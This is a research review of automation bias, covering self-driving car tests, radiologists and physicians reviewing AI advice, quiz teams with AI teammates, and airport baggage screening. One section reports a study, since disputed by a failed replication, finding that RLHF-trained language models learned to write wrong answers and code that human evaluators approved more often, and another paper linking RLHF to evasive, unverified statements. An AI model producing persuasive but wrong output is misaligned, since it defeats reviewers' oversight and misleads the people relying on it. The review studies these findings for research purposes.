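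### An obstacle behind the car in front

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), by Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, reports three experiments on a Swedish test track with 106 employees of Volvo Cars, none of whom worked on automated driving. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo that steered itself and followed another car at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved to avoid an inflatable car or a full garbage bag, revealing it about three seconds before the Volvo would reach it. Drivers could also have glimpsed the object from a bend, 11 to 14 seconds before reaching it.

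| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drivers** | 30 | 16 | 60 |
| **Instructions** | The car can drive itself, but supervise it | Two-page manual on the car's limits and the driver's responsibility | 30 minutes of training, including obstacles the car does not detect |
| **Reminders** | None | To watch the road | To watch the road; for half, also to hold the wheel |
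| **Hit the obstacle** | None, because the car braked | 5 (31%) | 16 (27%) |

In the first experiment, only one driver started steering before the car braked. Eleven had looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time during the drive, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

The reminders in the later experiments largely stopped drivers from looking away, but 21 of the 76 drivers (28%, 95% confidence interval about 19% to 39%) still hit the obstacle. Having to hold the wheel made no clear difference. In one experiment, nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold it crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who did not.

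Pipkorn and colleagues analysed the videos of these 76 drivers and reported that all but one watched the road throughout the last two seconds. Of those who crashed, about a third never put their hands on the wheel, about half never started steering, and none braked. All the drivers who avoided the obstacle had started steering at least one second before they reached it.

Attention still played some part. In the third experiment, six of the 16 drivers who crashed had looked away in the last five seconds, compared with three of the 44 who did not crash. Across both experiments, ten of the 21 drivers who crashed said they had not noticed the object until the car in front swerved, although their eyes were on the road when it first came into view.

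A driver who sees the garbage bag has detected an obstacle but not yet an automation error. The error is that the car won't avoid the bag, and drivers who expect it to may wait to see whether it does. At 70 km/h, drivers who brake as hard as the car did in the first experiment need about 34 metres to stop. With the bag 60 metres away, they have to start braking within about 1.3 seconds. Steering leaves a little more time.

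Gustavsson and colleagues analysed what the drivers said afterwards. As Pipkorn and colleagues report, 95% of those who crashed had expected the automation to act, despite the instructions. Some 77% realized too late, or never, that they had to intervene. Among those who avoided the obstacle, 85% said they had realized that they needed to act, in some cases late.

The crash rate doesn't show how much the automation contributed, because no group met the obstacle while driving manually. The drivers also knew they were in a test, with a safety driver in the car. Some of those who crashed in the second experiment said hitting the target probably wouldn't have been dangerous, and two of the five chose not to intervene. People may behave differently when a real car is blocking the road.

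Experiencing one failure did not clearly prepare drivers for the next. Halfway through the second experiment, the car drifted into the neighbouring lane, and six of the 16 drivers did not prevent it. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the bag. This fits the AutoCAMS results, in which experience with one kind of failure did little to prepare people for another, but 16 drivers are too few to rule out a benefit.

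### How much the trust ratings revealed

After the obstacle, drivers rated from 1 to 7 how much they had trusted the car to handle the situation. The average rating was 6.2 among drivers who crashed and 3.8 among those who did not. Pipkorn and colleagues divided the drivers into three groups by their ratings.

| Trust in the car to handle the obstacle | Crashed | Avoided it |
|---|---|---|
| High | 21 | 25 |
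| Middle | 0 | 4 |
| Low | 0 | 26 |

This relationship is much stronger than most of those in Patton's review. The correlation between high trust and crashing is about .50, so trust accounts for about 25% of the variation in who crashed. If you picked one driver who crashed and one who did not, and guessed that the one in the higher-trust group had crashed, you would be right about 77% of the time, counting pairs from the same group as half right.

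Even so, most drivers with high trust did not crash. An instructor who used these ratings to select people for extra training would choose 46 of the 76 drivers, and 25 of those 46 would have avoided the obstacle without it.

As in Skitka's experiment, people gave their ratings only afterwards, and Pipkorn and colleagues warn that the outcome may have influenced the answers. In the first experiment, where the car braked by itself, drivers' ratings averaged about 6. These drivers had received different instructions, but they had also just watched the car handle the situation.

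The question was also unusually specific. Drivers reported their trust in the car to deal with this obstacle, which is close to reporting whether they expected it to brake or steer. A general question before the drive, such as how trustworthy the system is, might have predicted crashes much less well.

The videos suggest that trust had more to do with when drivers acted than with when they noticed a problem. High-trust and low-trust drivers first showed surprise at about the same time, 7.6 and 7.3 seconds before reaching the obstacle. But the typical high-trust driver started steering 1.1 seconds before reaching it, compared with 1.9 seconds for the typical low-trust driver. Among drivers not already holding the wheel, those with high trust also took hold of it about 1.2 seconds later than those with low trust.

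Researchers can record how people behave before the obstacle appears, when the outcome can't yet influence their behaviour. Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, analysed the whole drive for 54 of these participants. Drivers were more likely to crash if they looked at the road less, kept their gaze fixed on one area or were slow to look up after a reminder. An algorithm that combined measures of all three very accurately identified those who crashed. The researchers developed it with these same drivers, so it may be less accurate with new ones. The share of time people look ahead can be a misleading measure of monitoring, because a driver with a fixed gaze can still score highly.

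### Trust and monitoring after a failure

Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, measured trust repeatedly during the drive instead of once at the end. Forty people each completed three simulator drives of about 15 minutes. The car drove itself, and they could watch YouTube videos but remained responsible for safety. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 eight times per drive, and eye-tracking glasses recorded how much they watched the video and the driving.

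The first drive took place in sunshine with no problems. The second had heavy rain and slight swerves, and participants were threatened with losing half their payment if they drove badly.

| | First drive (low risk) | Second drive (high risk) |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Manual takeovers | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Share of looking time spent on the video | 42% | 27% |

In this study, trust, use of the automation and monitoring changed together, as models of trust predict. But everyone did the low-risk drive first, and the researchers changed the weather, the steering and the payment at the same time. Drivers may have taken over because of the swerves, regardless of how much they trusted the system.

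In the third drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds, either early or late in the drive. Trust fell by an average of 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, but the difference was not significant.

When the failures came early, trust dropped after the first swerve, was rising again ten seconds after the second ended, and recovered fully in the roughly ten minutes that remained. Monitoring rose after the first swerve, then fell again more quickly than trust recovered. By the end of the drive, monitoring did not differ significantly from its level at the start.

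For part of the drive, people's trust was still recovering even though they were no longer watching the road more than usual. A researcher who treated low trust as a sign of careful monitoring would have overestimated how alert they were. The size of this gap is uncertain, because the analysis covers only about 20 people and compares trust at single moments with monitoring averaged over a minute.

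The drivers in Ebinger and colleagues' study had just seen the car leave its lane twice. They had no evidence that anyone had fixed the fault, and ten minutes of normal driving is weak evidence that it won't happen again. Ebinger and colleagues see the slow recovery of trust as a problem, because drivers lose some of the benefits of a system that is working again, and they suggest helping drivers recalibrate. But restoring trust faster could make drivers less prepared for a third swerve.

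The paper doesn't report how many drivers corrected the swerves or how long they took. A version of the experiment could measure error management by adding a silent failure near the end, when trust and monitoring have both recovered, and comparing takeover times with those of drivers who have seen no earlier failure.

### More automation and worse recovery

Designers also have to decide how much of a task to automate. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined 18 experiments that compared at least two *degrees of automation*. The degree is higher when automation recommends an action than when it only analyses information, and higher still when it also carries out the action.

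They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by performance, then correlated the ranks. A correlation of 1 means that performance improved with every increase in automation, and −1 means that it got worse every time.

| Measure | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | .51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | −.34 |
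| Workload | −.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | −.29 |

With more automation, people performed better in routine operation but worse after the automation failed. This is called the *lumberjack effect*, because taller trees fall farther. Performance after a failure seemed most likely to suffer when designers moved from automation that analyses information to automation that selects actions.

The evidence that performance gets worse after a breakdown is much weaker than the evidence for the routine benefit. The −.34 comes from only nine experiments. Performance got worse with more automation in five of them, showed no trend in two and improved at least slightly in two. The result is significant in the reported one-sided test (p = .03), but a two-sided test would give about .06. Two of the three most negative results came from AutoCAMS, where students had to go back to managing faults by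 hand.

A breakdown in this analysis means the automation stops completely and the operator has to do the task manually. That tests whether people can still do the work, but not whether they would notice a wrong output from automation that keeps running. The authors counted omission and commission errors as signs of poor awareness and grouped them with direct tests of what operators knew. Neither average alone therefore shows whether more automation makes people miss more errors.

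The kind of task automated may matter as much as the amount of automation. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, a 1999 experiment by Endsley and Kaber, people performed best when automation carried out the actions, but only while it worked. When it failed, those who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. Automating the choice between options lowered workload and improved awareness, but helped performance only slightly.

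### Results from realistic control rooms

Jamieson and Skraaning argue in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that the lumberjack effect may not apply to complex professional work. Only four of the 18 experiments used participants who weren't students, and one of those used military personnel on tasks outside their expertise. More automation improved routine performance in one of the four, worsened it in another and had no clear effect in the other two. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no trend.

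They add early results from their own experiment, in which licensed nuclear power plant operators worked through complex scenarios in a full control room simulator. They compared four levels of automation for the operating procedures. More automation did not significantly change routine performance or workload. It improved the operators' awareness of the situation, which is the opposite of what the meta-analysis would predict.

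These results challenge the claims about routine work and awareness, but they include no figure for performance after the automation failed, so they can't show that highly automated crews recover just as well. Finding no effect in a small group of experts is also weak evidence, particularly when the method counts any non-significant difference as a tie. Jamieson and Skraaning have doubts about this ranking method but used it to make their results comparable.

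Jamieson and Skraaning's paper responds to David Kaber, who acknowledges that experiments on levels of automation give conflicting results but wants to refine the levels rather than abandon them. Kaber argues that the levels are useful to designers and that nobody has a better replacement. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that finer levels would require even more data on human performance, which researchers have failed to collect for decades. They also point to airlines that gave up rigid levels because pilots combine autopilot functions in ways that don't fit a single scale.

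More recently, researchers have discussed what counts as an automation failure. *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), a commentary on a later paper by Skraaning and Jamieson, argues that the concept becomes less useful as one widens the boundaries of the system. In the Volvo test, for example, the car worked as designed when it ignored the garbage bag, but the car and driver together failed when they hit it. According to the commentary, classifying failures probably wouldn't directly help prevent them, but it could help testers identify hazards.

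Several differences in design could explain why the control room results don't match the meta-analysis. Most participants in the meta-analysis were students with a few hours of practice, who may have learned the task largely through the automation. Licensed operators already know the plant and can often infer what the automation should be doing. They also work in crews with written procedures, so a colleague may notice what one person misses. Automating a procedure may also leave each step visible to the crew, whereas an aid that chooses and carries out an action without showing how gives them less to follow.

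To settle the question, researchers would have to give groups of trained crews different degrees of automation and stage the same failures for each group. Some failures should stop the automation openly, to test whether crews can still do the work, and others should be silent, to test whether crews notice. A control group should handle the same events manually. Such a study would be expensive. If each crew met one silent failure, and the true catch rates were 80% with less automation and 50% with more, researchers would need about 39 crews per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

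## Tests of people who review AI output

If control room operators doubt the automation, they can check it against pressures, temperatures and written procedures. People who review a diagnosis, a report or a program from an AI model often have no comparable reference to check it against.

The errors also take more forms. In the spacecraft simulation, a few readings were enough to identify most faults. A medical summary can contain an invented symptom, a missing medicine, two mixed-up dates or a wrong conclusion drawn from correct facts, so researchers can't list in advance a few items that a proper check must cover. Language models write mistakes in the same confident prose as everything else, and the reviewer may not know enough to recognize them.

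In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) suggests that some outputs are much easier to check than others. A doctor can check a spot that AI has marked on a scan by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. None of the studies in the review tested this hypothesis directly.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

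In the best-known medical experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast scan looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were right, to build confidence in the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
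|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These differences are too large to dismiss, but they do not measure how much harm the wrong suggestions did. The radiologists did not rate the same mammograms without the AI, so some of the 12 may have been hard to rate even unaided. Because the scale has several categories, a radiologist can also give a wrong rating without following the AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a later simulation with trainee radiologists, handles this second problem better because it counts an answer as automation bias only when it matches the AI's wrong suggestion.

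Dratsch and colleagues also asked the radiologists how accurate they thought the AI was. They compared the answers between groups, which doesn't show whether the radiologists who rated the AI highest followed more of its errors.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers judged 60 mammography cases alone and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The researchers chose the cases so that the tool was wrong on 28 of them. On 14 cancers that the tool had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI.

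On 14 healthy cases where the tool had marked something suspicious, the readers cleared 39% with AI and 21% without it. This fits Sánchez's point about the effort of checking, since a false mark, unlike a missing one, shows the reader where to look.

The readers' eye movements changed far less than their results. On scans with missed cancers, they fixated 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without it, and each fixation was about 0.02 seconds shorter with AI. They may have looked at the cancers but given them too little weight, as some students did with the nitrogen flow in the spacecraft simulation. But these figures are averages over whole scans, so there could have been a larger change at the cancer itself.

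Experience helped more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers looked for swellings in brain arteries. When the AI marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without AI. The study had too few readers in each group to show that experts are immune to automation bias, and it did affect very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment.

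### Physicians and wrong language-model advice

Qazi and colleagues tested open-ended diagnosis in a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

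| Average score over all six cases | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

These averages include three cases in which both groups received unaltered advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the second group's top-diagnosis score on the cases with errors was about 62%, which is 29 points lower than the other group's average. The score gives half marks for a reasonable alternative diagnosis, so it isn't a catch rate.

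The course did not make the physicians in this trial immune to wrong advice. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. Its main results also don't include a measure of trust.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested physicians with CORA, a system they built to answer dermatology questions and cite medical sources. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions. For each one, they gave an initial answer, saw CORA's answer and citations, judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer, and then gave a final answer. CORA produced all of its errors without the researchers planting any.

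The published counts make it possible to separate the 736 decisions by whether CORA was right:

| Share answered correctly | CORA right (644) | CORA wrong (92) | All (736) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians before advice | 73% | 52% | 70.8% |
| CORA alone | 100% | 0% | 87.5% |
| Physicians after advice | 90% | 34% | 82.6% |

Chanda and colleagues report that physicians whose first answer was right kept it against wrong advice 64.6% of the time. That figure leaves out the 44 decisions in which the physician's first answer and CORA's advice were both wrong, none of which ended with a right answer. If they are included, physicians reached the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions with wrong advice.

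Physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that no citation supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought that at least one did. They also accepted right advice more often when they thought that a citation supported it (77% against 34%). Their judgment of the citations therefore predicted how often they followed CORA much better than it predicted whether they should have.

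It is less clear that the citations caused the changes of mind. The researchers told physicians to judge the citations separately from the answer, but a physician who finds an answer convincing may judge its citations more favorably.

### Lower trust in advice that people still accept

In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) measured trust and behaviour on every case. They recruited 59 nurses and nine physicians through an online panel. Each participant read 21 short cases with AI recommendations, 11 of which were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, rated it on a seven-point trust scale, and then learned whether they had been right.

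Participants rejected half of the wrong recommendations and 16.5% of the right ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.0. The 50% catch rate may be slightly too high, because the researchers counted 50 missing responses as rejections. If all 50 were for wrong recommendations, the catch rate among recorded responses would be 46%.

Trust was 0.77 points lower for wrong recommendations than for right ones, after adjusting for differences between people and cases, so the ratings contained some information about which advice was wrong. But if the ratings are normally distributed, a randomly chosen wrong recommendation would get a lower rating than a randomly chosen right one only about 62% of the time. The corresponding figure for a d′ of 1.0 is about 76%, so a researcher would learn more from the accept-or-reject decisions, which participants made on the same screen. The trust score also included a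 question about how likely the person was to act on the advice, which should have brought it closer to behaviour.

More than half of the recommendations were wrong, and participants learned after each case whether the recommendation had been right. Both conditions should have made them more careful, so people who see errors less often and get no feedback might catch an even smaller share of them.

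### Expert trivia teams with two AI teammates

Some results look far better. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams. Before each round, a team picked two AI systems from a pool of 16, which competitors had built from models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

For the bonus questions, the players first agreed on an answer. They then saw each AI's answer, its stated confidence and an explanation before giving a final answer. The researchers did not plant errors, but the question writers looked for topics that people or AI systems find hard.

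| 1,440 bonus decisions | Right |
|---|---|
| Players' first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the team's AIs, chosen at random | 59.4% |
| At least one of the two AIs | 77.6% |
| Final team answer | 81.7% |

Teams missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt a right AI answer, and wrong AI answers misled them on 1.7% of the questions they had right at first. These rates are much lower than in the medical studies, but much of the gap comes from different denominators. The denominator for the 1.7% includes questions where the AIs agreed with the players' right answers and so could not have misled them.

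In the CORA study, the rate at which physicians gave up a right answer after wrong advice depends heavily on the denominator. This happened 17 times, which is 35% of the 48 cases in which they were right and CORA was wrong, but only 3% of the 521 answers they had right at first.

The quiz also made errors easier to catch. Up to three experts could discuss each question, and they had committed to an answer before seeing the AIs' answers. They could often recognize a right answer they had failed to recall, but a correct diagnosis is harder to recognize when it needs several steps of reasoning. When only one AI was wrong, the other's answer might contradict it.

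Teams lost that last protection when both AIs gave the same wrong answer, and the share of right answers they abandoned rose above 10%. When one AI repeated the players' own wrong answer, they failed to adopt the other AI's right answer 64.5% of the time.

The order in which teams picked their AIs gives a behavioural measure of trust. At the in-person tournament, it correlated at .76 with the points the AIs earned, so the teams had a fairly accurate idea of which systems were better. But they could not tell from this which answer to believe on a particular question. The AIs' stated confidence helped little either, as teams that relied on it were right only 52.3% of the time.

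### Planted errors in text and code

In a 2024 OpenAI paper, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. AI models trained to write critiques found more bugs than contractors paid to review the code, but they also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with the AI critics found about as many bugs as the critics alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. Measuring the benefit of adding a person therefore required counting false reports as well as bugs found.

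Tests that use text can include errors written to be persuasive. In a 2022 OpenAI experiment by Saunders and colleagues, people looked for flaws in summaries, some of which were written to mislead. They found more flaws when they could read critiques by an AI model.

Planted errors like these may differ from the errors a model makes on its own, especially if the model was trained on people's approval and learned to write what they find convincing.

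### When training makes errors harder to catch

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether a common training method has this effect. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second scores highly. If people approve of answers that only sound right, the first model can learn to write more of them.

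The researchers used two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test inputs. The evaluators judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which.

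For the story questions, the researchers used two versions of the scoring model, one trained on judgments of this task and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they imitated how the students checked code by rewarding code that passed the two simplest tests.

| | Wrong outputs caught, before → after training | Judgments that were wrong, before → after training |
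|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific scoring | 59% → 35% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, general scoring | 53% → 30% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | 70% → 52% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training made evaluators approve more outputs but hardly improved the outputs' accuracy. With the task-specific scoring, evaluators did worse than a coin toss. Even these catch rates overstate how often evaluators caught errors, because the researchers counted an answer of "50% sure" as a rejection.

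The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators tried. A study that measured only checking effort would have found a small improvement, even though the catch rate fell by 18 points.

### A failed replication

Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll later examined the code and repeated part of the training. They report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the program cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The scoring model was not given the story at all. The model being trained could therefore learn to sound convincing but had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

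The critics retrained a newer model with the full stories and the general scoring. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and it showed no sign of gaining approval at the expense of accuracy. When they cut the stories short again, the newer model learned little, but the misleading pattern did not return. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators or retrain the programming model. The program had also cut short about a third of the programming problems, but the critics doubt that this explains most of the effect there.

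The original researchers defend their design in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, arguing that cutting long inputs is common in training and that hiding the story imitates evaluators who have no time to read it.

The criticism seriously weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading, at least for the story questions. But the people who judged the outputs still caught fewer errors from one version of a model than from another of similar accuracy. An organisation that has measured its reviewers' catch rate should therefore measure it again when the model changes, even if the new model scores the same on accuracy tests.

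*Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives some independent support for the general concern. In its experiments, RLHF raised satisfaction ratings and also made empty, evasive and unverified statements more common. The paper did not test whether people noticed these statements.

### When people with AI beat the better of the two

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone covers 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came from tasks that involved making decisions, and results were significantly better on tasks that involved creating content. The average loss is somewhat larger in the group's newer, self-updating analysis.

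Reviewers improve on AI alone only if they correct more errors than they introduce. In the CORA study, physicians ended with the right answer in 31 cases where CORA was wrong, and with the wrong answer in 67 cases where it was right. They lost a net 36 correct decisions, so they scored 82.6%, while CORA alone would have scored 87.5%. If they continued to correct CORA's wrong answers and overturn its right ones at the same rates, their review would improve on CORA only if its accuracy were below about 76%.

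As AI gets more accurate, a reviewer who disagrees with it is more likely to be wrong. In the 219 cases where only the physician or only CORA was right at first, CORA was right in 171. Telling these physicians to trust their own judgment more would have led them to reject more good advice than bad.

Other medical trials had similar results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for physicians using only conventional resources and 92% for GPT-4 alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two later trials. In one, on managing patients' care, GPT-4 raised physicians' scores, but not clearly above those of GPT-4 alone. In the other (Everett and colleagues, 2026), physicians did better with AI whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own, but again not clearly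 better than the AI alone.

The trivia teams are an exception. Their final accuracy was higher than that of either AI, and even higher than the 77.6% they would have reached by always choosing the better AI answer. The players had knowledge that the AIs lacked, and could tell reasonably often which answer was right. Physicians have much less to add when they review a model that has more knowledge than they do about nearly every case.

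### Remedies and their effect on the catch rate

Warren and colleagues sort most remedies for overreliance into those that get people to weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand the AI.

Cognitive forcing, such as making people answer before seeing the AI's answer, belongs to the former. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Buçinca and colleagues tested three forcing designs against ordinary explanations. The forcing designs made people follow wrong advice less often, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. A team choosing between designs by user ratings would have picked a less effective one. The physicians in the CORA study and the trivia players also answered first, so their results may already include some of this benefit.

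Explanations have a weaker record. *AI Consilium* summarizes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when they saw pictures showing what the AI had focused on. In the trivia tournaments, people tended to believe explanations that contained quotations and repeated words from the question. Signs that the AI had understood the question were a better guide to whether its answer was right. Pointing to specific evidence in the question was the only feature associated with both people's belief and a correct answer.

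The wording of a warning can also matter. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which people sorted images by whether they contained more dark or light cells. The researchers told one group that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, another that it was right 80% of the time, and a third nothing. On the type of image where the AI gave wrong advice, the first group made errors 13% of the time, the second 20% and the third 29%. The warning did not noticeably harm performance where the AI was right, but most of those images were so easy that almost nobody got them wrong. On harder material, a warning might also make people reject good advice.

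Other AI models can provide a second opinion. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, three of which were deliberately wrong. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, based on accuracy ratings by three other AI models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

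The result is promising, but the score averages right and wrong advice together, so the traffic light may have helped physicians reject errors, accept good recommendations, or both. The physicians also received two kinds of help at once. A follow-up study could test each kind separately and record how many wrong recommendations the light flagged. If the other models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light will be green and may reassure a physician who had doubts, much as two agreeing AIs misled the trivia teams.

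Studies of these remedies seldom show whether trust changed along with the catch rate. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of medical studies, found 11 that had measured people's attitudes to AI beforehand, but none tested whether those attitudes affected performance. People with negative attitudes agreed with AI less often, but they may have rejected more wrong advice, more right advice or both.

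### Finding the right answers when AI knows more

It is hard to establish which outputs are wrong when the AI is better at the task than the reviewer, and perhaps than the researcher.

**Seeded errors** avoid part of the problem, because the researcher needs to know only what they changed. They work even for material that few people could have written. But the original may already contain an unnoticed error, as with the hospital's medication lists. Seeding also tests only errors that someone thought to plant, so it doesn't show whether reviewers would catch the mistakes a very capable model makes by itself.

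Later outcomes can show that both the AI and the experts were wrong. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, used two years of follow-up to establish which women had cancer. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial, MASAI, that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Between screenings, cancer appeared in 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it.

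That result is reassuring about the whole screening process, but it doesn't show how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught. They could have caught most of them, or the AI could have made so few that catching them hardly mattered. Outcomes also take years to arrive, and the decision being judged can affect them. If a doctor follows wrong advice to treat a healthy patient, the patient's continued good health will make the treatment look successful.

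**Expert panels** are quicker, but they can miss the same errors as the reviewer. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) shows how much the choice of experts can affect scores. Participants labelled medical images with AI support, and the researchers scored them against the original labels and then against an independent panel of radiologists. The panel found signs of disease in 19 images originally labelled healthy, so participants who had spotted those signs had first been marked wrong. Leaving out 23 ambiguous images lowered the measured rate of over-reliance from 15.6% to 11.4%, with no change in participants' behaviour.

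Experts can establish the right answers more reliably if they have more time than the reviewers. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, three to five people with no time limit had established the right answers to the story questions. But if the AI is better than all of the experts, some of its right answers will count as errors, and reviewers will lose marks for accepting them.

**Computer-checked proofs** could be used to test reviewers without relying on anyone's opinion of the steps. A program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the ones before. Researchers could put an error into a written version of a proof that has passed and test whether mathematicians find the error, even if none of them could have produced the proof. The program doesn't check whether the formal statement means what people intended, so researchers would have to test separately whether reviewers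 notice a proof of the wrong theorem.

Tests for computer programs work similarly but cover only the inputs that someone thought to include. The programming problems in Wen and colleagues' experiment came with 34 tests on average, and the students wrote only a few of their own, so wrong programs could get past them. Most diagnoses, legal opinions and business reports can't be checked by either method, so researchers have to combine seeded errors with expert judgment and, when they can wait for them, outcomes.

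## Measuring error catching in daily operation

People in an experiment usually expect the automation to fail at some point, and nobody gets hurt if they miss an error. At work, failures may be months apart, and missing one can cause harm. An organisation that wants to know how many errors its staff catch therefore has to measure this on the job, where it seldom knows which outputs are wrong. It can plant test items, recheck a sample of past decisions, analyse logs of what people accepted and rejected, or study incidents.

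### Planted threats in airport baggage

Airports have planted test items in daily work for about two decades. Security officers, called screeners, look at X-ray images of passengers' bags and decide whether each bag needs a search. A system called *threat image projection* (TIP) occasionally inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real bag. The system records a hit if the screener flags the bag in time and a miss otherwise. In both cases, it then shows the screener a message that the threat was artificial. According to Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, about 1–4% of images contain a planted threat.

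The hit rate is the share of planted threats that screeners catch while doing their real job. It can also show when performance drops. In a four-month field study, *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023), screeners worked for up to an hour without a break. Their hit rate fell over time only when they had many images to analyse per minute.

Some planted threats look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 TIP images from a European airport where the hit rate was 88%. Thirty-four percent of the images had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation. For example, a bomb might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it.

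These flaws seem to distort the hit rate only slightly. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 other screeners search the same images. Threats that lay at an odd angle to everything around them were easier to find, but the researchers estimate that removing this clue would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. The choice of bag mattered much more, with the detection rate about 10 percentage points lower when uncluttered bags were excluded. An attacker would probably choose a cluttered bag, so the 88% hit rate overstates the share of real threats screeners would find.

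The hit rate also can't distinguish a skilled screener from one who flags bags too readily. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) explains that TIP gives no valid false alarm rate for cabin baggage. If a screener flags a bag that contains a real knife, the system logs an alarm without a planted threat, as it does for a false alarm. The rate of alarms without a planted threat ranged from 0% to 19% among the 333 screeners studied. Hold baggage is easier to test because the screeners often don't see the passengers, so the system can show them complete stored images, including harmless bags, and count false alarms on the harmless ones.

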